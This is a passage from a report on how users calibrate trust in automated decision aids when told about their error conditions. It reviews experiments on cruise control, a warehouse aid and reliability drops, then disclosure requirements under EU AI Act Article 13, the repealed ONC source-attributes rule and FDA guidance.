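An accurate description can have a similar effect if users apply it too widely, as participants did with the exam questions. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020) reports signs of this in a driving-simulator study. All 78 drivers learned how to operate adaptive cruise control, and half also received detailed information about its limits. The drivers who received this information scored 93% on a test of how the system works, and the others scored 66%.

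The system did not respond to three hazards: a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a vehicle partly out of the lane. The better-informed drivers were more likely to switch it off for the motorcycle, but not for the other two. When they switched it off, they did so sooner and kept further from the hazard. They were also more likely to switch it off in another situation, where it was already correctly slowing the car for a slow vehicle ahead.

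A driver loses very little by switching off a cruise control that is working, so this may have been sensible caution. With a decision aid, the same habit would mean replacing right answers with worse ones. The comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers used a screening questionnaire to place drivers in the two groups, which may therefore have differed in what they knew before the lesson.

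### Misstated reliability

A misleading claim about overall reliability is a simpler kind of wrong description, and researchers have studied it for longer. In work for Deere & Company, Mayer and colleagues first read 53 students one of two accounts of a warehouse system. One described an untested prototype whose makers expected it to perform at a low level, and the other described a proven product that would make no errors. Students who heard the favorable account expected the system to perform as intended 95% of the time, compared with 72% for those who heard the unfavorable one. Ten minutes earlier, both groups had expected about 89% from automation in general.

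The researchers then tested whether such accounts change what people do. Sixty younger and sixty older adults matched package labels while an automated aid monitored trucks being loaded, and they had to send off each truck when it was full. They could look at a truck to check the aid, but couldn't match labels while they looked. The aid was 90% reliable, so the promise of no errors was false and the prediction of poor performance was arguably too pessimistic. A third group was told only that the aid was very reliable but could stay silent about a full truck (a *miss*) or announce that a truck was full when it wasn't (a *false alarm*).

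During the first twenty minutes, younger adults who had heard the flattering account depended on the aid 58% of the time. The figure was 41% after the discouraging account and 35% after the explanation of errors. Older adults depended on the aid more, whatever they had heard. Among them, behaviour differed significantly only between those who had heard the flattering account and those who had heard the explanation of errors.

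The group that heard about the kinds of error had expectations of the aid as high as the flattered group's, but checked it about as often as the discouraged group. Mayer and colleagues suggest that knowing about the errors made them easier to notice and remember. They conclude that specific knowledge of possible errors can "inappropriately decrease dependence" on a system.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the points at stake. Sending off a truck correctly earned 100 points, and sending one too early or too late lost 200. One truck in ten was affected, so checking every truck was worth up to 30 points a truck on average, as much as a younger participant earned by matching three packages. A quick look at each truck might well have been worth the time.

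In the camouflage experiments, telling students why the aid might err made them rely on it more. Telling people how the warehouse aid might err was associated with less reliance. The two groups received different information, and the comparisons also differed, because the other warehouse groups had heard about the company's history and testing instead of hearing nothing. A developer can't assume that telling users about failures will always make them more careful.

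### How quickly experience corrects a description

In the warehouse experiment, the accounts no longer had a significant effect on either age group after the first twenty-minute block, which contained forty trucks and four errors. Mayer and colleagues conclude that the effect fades with experience. However, in the second block younger adults still obeyed alarms 62% of the time after the flattering account and 47% after the discouraging one. With twenty people in each group and large differences between individuals, a fifteen-point gap was too small to detect reliably. In an earlier pilot with 13 usable participants, the effect lasted all thirty minutes. Experience probably weakened the effect of the false accounts, but the data don't show that it eliminated it.

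Mayer and colleagues summarise a similar result from a 2007 luggage-screening experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann. Some screeners believed that their aid was an "expert" and others that it was a "novice". When the aid was 90% reliable, the label made no difference. When it was 70% reliable, screeners relied more on the "expert" at first, then less as it made mistakes. In the speed-dating experiments, Yin and colleagues also found that a model's stated accuracy mattered less after people had seen its actual score.

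The warehouse experiment also shows that people learn some parts of an error pattern more easily than others. Half of the participants had an aid whose only errors were false alarms, so it was always right when it stayed silent. The other half had an aid whose only errors were missed full trucks, so it was always right when it raised an alarm. Nobody told them which they had. The table shows how often younger adults obeyed an alarm.

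| Block of forty trucks | Aid's reliability | Alarms sometimes false | Alarms always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 47% | 68% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 72% |
| 4 | 60% | 34% | 79% |

Participants gradually learned how far to trust the alarms, but not how far to trust the aid's silence. In the first block, people whose aid never missed a full truck relied on its silence 32% of the time, and those whose aid sometimes missed one did so 31% of the time. The difference was not significant in that block or any later one. Half of the participants had an aid that never missed a full truck, and telling them so would have given them information they did not learn from eighty minutes of practice.

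Users also take longer to correct a description that is only slightly wrong. Suppose the user who read that the bird aid fails on sparrows sees the true answer every time. If the aid is really right on 95% of sparrows, it has an 86% chance of getting the next three right. If it were right on only 20%, that chance would be less than 1%. Three sparrows should therefore be enough to make her doubt the description, but telling 80% accuracy from 90% takes about a hundred cases.

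Rare kinds of case take even longer. If woodpeckers made up 4% of pictures, a user would have to look through about 75 to see three. She also needs to learn the right answers. A driver whose cruise control ignores a motorcycle sees it getting closer, but a birdwatcher may never find out what the bird was.

Users also can't judge warnings about rare failures well from experience. Suppose an aid fails on one in 500 cases of a certain kind. A user who handles a hundred of them has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. If she sees none, she can't tell the warning from a false one and may drop it, as the drivers on the real road tended to do with limits they never encountered.

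### When the model changes

An update can make a true description false. Suppose a developer repairs the bird aid so that it gets 90% of woodpeckers right. The 60% user still has the old description, so she names every wren and woodpecker herself. She gets 83.3% of the thirty pictures right, the same as before the repair. But the aid alone would now get 85%, and a user whose description had been corrected to list only wrens would get 88.3%.

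Cabrera and colleagues cite practitioners who have found that fixing some of an aid's failures can also cause new ones. Suppose the same update leaves the aid right on only 20% of finches, which make up five of the twenty pictures it used to handle well.

| State of the aid | User accepts every answer | User follows the old description | User follows a corrected description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 73.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
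| Woodpeckers repaired | 85% | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| Woodpeckers repaired, finches broken | 72.5% | 70.8% | 82.5% |

In the last row, the aid's overall accuracy has changed by less than a point, so a general statement of accuracy would still be almost right. But the description is wrong about woodpeckers and leaves out finches, and a user who follows it does worse than she would with no description. Condition-specific descriptions therefore need more maintenance than overall figures, because an update can change where an aid fails without changing how often it fails.

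Bansal and colleagues advise developers to avoid updates that introduce errors on cases where users have learned to trust the aid. In related work, they showed that an update can raise an aid's accuracy and still lower the accuracy of the user and aid working together. Following their advice would keep old descriptions usable for longer, but it may mean giving up some accuracy. Developers who get their model from another company also don't control its updates.

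Users are unlikely to notice such a change quickly on their own. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which sixty people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each of twelve scenarios, participants learned over at least sixty screens how reliable the aid was, then inspected a hundred more while its reliability stayed the same or fell, unannounced, by five or ten percentage points. They pressed a button marked "Failure" when they first judged that the aid had got worse.

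The researchers fitted a curve for the chance that a person had pressed the button after a given number of screens. The table gives the chances for a typical participant, calculated for this report from the published coefficients.

| Starting reliability | Actual drop | After 20 screens | After 40 screens | After 100 screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 13% | 55% |
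| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 53% | 94% |
| 75% | None | 2% | 7% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 21% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 49% | 91% |

Even when the aid's reliability fell by ten percentage points, which doubles the errors of an aid that starts at 90%, about half of the participants had not reported a problem after forty screens. Tan and colleagues emphasise that people needed a larger drop before reporting a problem if the aid had started out more reliable. After a hundred screens, half of the participants had reported a drop of 4.6 points if the aid started at 90%, and a drop of 2.5 points if it started at 75%. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who have learned to expect high reliability dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

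The lower figure partly reflects false reports, though. Almost a third of typical participants whose aid started at 75% would have reported a decline by the hundredth screen even if nothing had changed, because errors are so common at 75% that a chance run of them looks like a decline.

These conditions were also much easier than ordinary use. Participants knew that reliability might fall, checked each output and had a button for reporting a change. They had to notice a change in the overall error rate, whereas an update can affect accuracy on just one subgroup. If finches make up 4% of pictures, a fall in accuracy on them from 95% to 20% lowers the aid's overall accuracy by only three points. A user watching overall accuracy would probably take a long time to notice the fall, although one who kept a record of finches would notice it soon.

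The last block of the warehouse experiment suggests that people may not change their behaviour even when an aid becomes much less reliable. Without telling anyone, Mayer and colleagues cut the aid's reliability from 90% to 60%, which raised the number of errors in a block from four to sixteen. Younger adults whose aid raised false alarms obeyed 35% of its alarms in the block before the drop and 34% after it. Older adults with the same kind of aid went from 50% to 55%. The researchers did not test these changes, and many participants were already checking most alarms, so they may have had little reason to change. Those who obeyed alarms without checking now sent off many more trucks that weren't full.

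### Keeping a description honest

Developers can attach a date to each description, name the model version it applies to, keep a general caveat beside it, or remind users of it from time to time. Few of these remedies have any experimental support.

Users can see from a date that a description is old, but not whether it has become false, and most don't know when the model last changed. A version number is more useful if software compares the running version with the one the developer tested and withdraws a note when they don't match. But if the note vanishes, users may conclude that the fault is gone. Replacing it with a line such as "not retested since the last update" would avoid that. No experiment in this report tested dates, version numbers or notes that expire.

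A general caveat is supposed to stop users from reading a list of faults as complete, which in the formula means keeping d small. Whether it does is still unknown. In the traffic flow and bird experiments, everyone who got a specific description also got a general statement, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the general statement. A caveat could also do harm if it keeps users doubting ordinary pictures on which the aid is nearly always right, because that would cancel the gain from leaving those pictures off the list.

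Listing the kinds of case that the developer has tested and found sound may work better, because it removes the ambiguity. Pennycook and colleagues did something similar with headlines, and found that marking some true headlines as verified removed the implied truth effect. The bird aid's developer could publish three short lists: birds on which the aid often fails, birds on which it does well, and birds nobody has tested. Users could then tell whether a bird missing from the first list was one the aid does well on or one nobody has tested. The lists would be longer than a single warning, and people might not read them.

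Beggiato recommends periodic reminders on a car's display because his experiments showed that drivers forget limits they never encounter. He did not test the reminders. Tan and colleagues suggest that interfaces show an aid's recent record so that users can see a trend in scattered errors. This is also a proposal, and it can work only where someone establishes the right answers soon enough to keep the record up to date.

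Without depending on users, the developer can retest every published description after each update. This needs few cases when the claimed weakness is large. On twenty woodpecker pictures with known answers, an aid that still gets 20% right should name about four correctly, and a repaired one that gets 90% right should name about eighteen. The test would show that the woodpecker warning was out of date, but it would not reveal the new trouble with finches. The developer could find that only by searching the whole range of cases again.

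## What laws and product documents ask developers to state

A developer who has tested a description still has to decide where to publish it and for whom. For some aids, regulators partly decide this by listing what the accompanying documents must contain. The lists cover both overall accuracy and the conditions that affect it, but the requirements for the conditions are much looser.

### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

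The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Article 13 sets out the instructions that must come with a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. The *provider*, who develops the system, writes these instructions for the *deployer*, the organisation or professional who uses it at work.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

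The table goes through the relevant clauses of Article 13(3), using the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*.

| Clause | What the instructions must contain | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(ii), first part | The "level of accuracy" found in testing "and which can be expected" | Global |
| (b)(ii), second part | "Known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy | Condition-specific |
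| (b)(iii) | Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Condition-specific, but about harm |
| (b)(v) | "When appropriate", performance for specific people or groups | Condition-specific |
| (b)(vi) | "When appropriate", specifications for the input data | Condition-specific |
| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output | Either |
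| (d) | Measures for human oversight | Possibly a remedy |
| (c) and (e) | Changes planned in advance, expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates | About upkeep |

The words "which can be expected" matter because a provider can report a test that overstates how well a system will perform in use. The unbalanced diagnostic aid described earlier did far better on its training cases than on separate test cases, and only the lower figure would have helped a deployer predict its performance on new patients.

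The clause on circumstances comes closest to requiring a condition-specific description, but the provider doesn't have to state whether or how far accuracy falls. "Accuracy may vary with age and blood pressure" would arguably be enough, but a doctor couldn't use that sentence to identify the patients for whom the system is less accurate, because it applies to every patient.

The clause on groups is stricter, since "performance" suggests a number, but it covers only groups of people. Under it, the provider of a tool that reads X-rays might have to report the tool's accuracy on women, while accuracy on blurred images would come under the looser wording about circumstances.

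Accuracy figures for groups can also hide a failure completely. Bansal and colleagues imagine a hospital classifier that errs only for older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. If it is wrong on 40% of those patients, and the four combinations of age and blood pressure are equally common, its accuracy would be as follows.

| | High blood pressure | Low blood pressure | All patients |
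|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Younger patients | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| All patients | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A provider who reported accuracy by age, and then by blood pressure, would report 80% for all four groups. The instructions would look thorough, but readers couldn't tell from them where the aid fails. A doctor who is right 75% of the time for every kind of patient could raise the team's accuracy from 80% to 87.5% by deciding the cases in the two bad combinations herself, but only if someone had tested the combinations and told her which they were. Article 13 allows the provider to report combinations but does not mention them.

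The article also doesn't require the provider to state coverage. A deployer who reads about one weakness can't tell whether it explains most of the errors or a tenth of them. And since the clause is limited to "known" circumstances, a provider who has not looked for failures has little to list. (Other articles of the Act deal with testing and risk management.)

Article 13 also requires the information to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Completeness conflicts with conciseness, and users need conciseness because they have to remember what they read. Cabrera and colleagues made simplicity one of their three principles for this reason. Of the four requirements, "correct" applies most directly to descriptions that an update has made false.

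### The US rule on predictive tools

A US rule for hospital software was more detailed, but it lasted barely two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a readmission risk score, had to include a set of facts about the tool. The rule's term for these facts was "source attributes", and officials also referred to the "AI model card" requirements, according to Covington (2026).

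ONC's guide to the rule, *Decision support interventions* (2024), reproduces the full list of 31. By this report's count, eight of them bear directly on how often or where the tool fails:

- Three concern its validity (roughly, how well its predictions match what happens) on data like the training data, on data from elsewhere, and on the hospital's own data.
- Three concern its fairness on the same three sets of data, which a developer would normally show by comparing groups of patients.
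- Two concern conditions: the "tasks, situations, or populations" for which the developer cautions against using the tool, and its known risks and limitations.

The other 23 cover things like who built the tool, who paid for it, how the developer trained it and how often it changes. A buyer may need all of these, but few would help a doctor decide whether to trust the score for one patient. Neither entry on conditions required developers to state a failure rate.

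For eleven of the attributes, including validity on outside data and on the hospital's own data, the rule required the software to indicate when information was not available. This helped keep readers from mistaking a missing result for a good one. However, the requirement applied to whole tests, so a developer who had tested the tool on outside data but never on dialysis patients did not have to disclose that.

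Hospitals could also edit the attributes and add their own. A hospital that found the tool unreliable on its dialysis patients could have recorded that where other staff could find it.

Few clinicians seem to have looked at the source attributes. The software had to deliver the prediction while the clinician was using it, but it only had to make the attributes accessible to "a limited set of identified users". ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!", which is hard to do during a night shift.

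ONC abolished the requirement in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October 2026. The change takes effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule removes all the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

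ONC's main reason was that developers reported little interest from clinical users, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The earlier proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on AI in hospitals, gives two more reasons: compliance costs discouraged investment, and ONC regards algorithm safety as a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination.

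If clinicians did not open the page, it can't have improved their decisions about patients, so ONC has a point. But the reports came from developers, who bore the cost of the requirement. They also concern a long page that clinicians had to look for, so they are weak evidence about whether a short note beside the score would have helped. Few of the statements tested in this report's experiments would meet the standard of demonstrated utility either.

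Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic reports that some argued the document was mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. On that view, ONC judged the document by the behaviour of people who were not its main readers.

### FDA guidance on medical devices

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), encourages manufacturers to provide clear labelling that explains what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it, according to a summary by Greenberg Traurig (2025). "Limitations" could mean either a general caveat or a list of conditions in which the AI fails.

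The guidance remained a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that it had become a top priority for the following twelve months. Even a final version would be a recommendation that does not bind manufacturers the way a regulation does. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the predictive tools inside patient-record software fall outside the FDA's device review, so with the end of the source attributes, only the rule against discrimination applies to them.

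In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, the FDA (2026) asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes information given to patients any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also acknowledges that some users may be unable to identify wrong outputs and may rely on them. The disclaimer is a global limitation statement that also offers a remedy. Patients who follow it will get a better answer, but it doesn't help them decide which outputs to ask a doctor about first.

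Condition-specific labelling will be harder to write for these devices, because they may accept open-ended questions and may behave differently when their model, prompts or search sources change.

### Which sentences a doctor could use

The rules differ in wording, but the sentences that would satisfy them fall into a few types. The table sorts invented examples by type for a hospital's readmission score, using the figures for the classifier above.

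| Sentence in the document | Kind | Could a doctor act on it for one patient? |
|---|---|---|
| "80% accurate in testing" | Global | No, though she could use it to decide whether to consult the score at all |
| "Accuracy may vary with age and blood pressure" | Global in effect, because it names no subgroup | No |
| "60% accurate for patients over 65 with high blood pressure" | Condition-specific | Yes, if she knows how often she is right about such patients |
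| "Not for patients under 18" | Condition-specific | Yes, and the software could withhold the score |
| "Needs a blood test from the past 48 hours" | Condition-specific | Yes, by ordering one |
| "Accuracy at this hospital: not available" | Global | No, but the hospital could measure it |
| "Clinicians should use their own judgement" | Global | No |

The second sentence is easy to mistake for a specific description because it uses the same vocabulary. A quick test is whether it would lead a reader to treat two patients differently.

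On Microsoft's help page for its spreadsheet formula, the advice about arithmetic passes that test, but the general caveat does not. Passing the test is not enough if readers must already know the answer to apply the sentence, as with the accuracy card for traffic lights.

### From the buyer to the person deciding

A hospital's purchasing committee and a doctor on the ward need different information from a document. The committee decides whether to buy the tool, for which patients and with what supervision. Overall accuracy and a list of unsuitable uses are reasonable information for those decisions. The doctor decides about one patient at a time, and the instructions that Article 13 requires may never reach her unless the hospital passes on the relevant facts. In a small practice, the same person may do both jobs.

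The committee can sometimes act on a condition so that the doctor doesn't have to. If the instructions rule out patients under 18, the hospital can stop the score from appearing in their records. This works only for conditions that the software can detect, and people may misread a missing answer, as clinicians did when they saw an AI abstain.

For other conditions, somebody has to turn a sentence in the instructions into a briefing or a note on the screen. Most experiments in this report began after that step, with cards, slides and notes that researchers had written for the decision-makers. Their results are therefore a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by doing this work with a supplier's document than to the effect of sending the document alone. A closer parallel to sending the document alone is the case of the drivers who read the owner's manual for their cruise control and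 still tended to forget limits they never encountered.

Hospitals can also generate descriptions from their own records. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, a pilot in which Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). This figure applies to a specific condition that reviewers can identify in every case, because they know whether the AI approved the request. It would justify careful review of every request the AI does not approve.

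The figure may not be an error rate. If the developers designed the AI to approve only clear cases and leave the rest to people, a later approval doesn't mean the AI made a mistake. The reviewers may also have been wrong. But nobody outside the programme would have had even this figure if the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had not sued for the records.

Without the federal rule, American hospitals that want such information will have to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, require them again with every model update, and keep their own record of overridden alerts and reversed outputs. A hospital that follows this advice could also require the number of right and wrong answers for each condition, and the share of all known errors that the listed conditions cover. With those figures, it could work out which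 warnings are worth showing its doctors.
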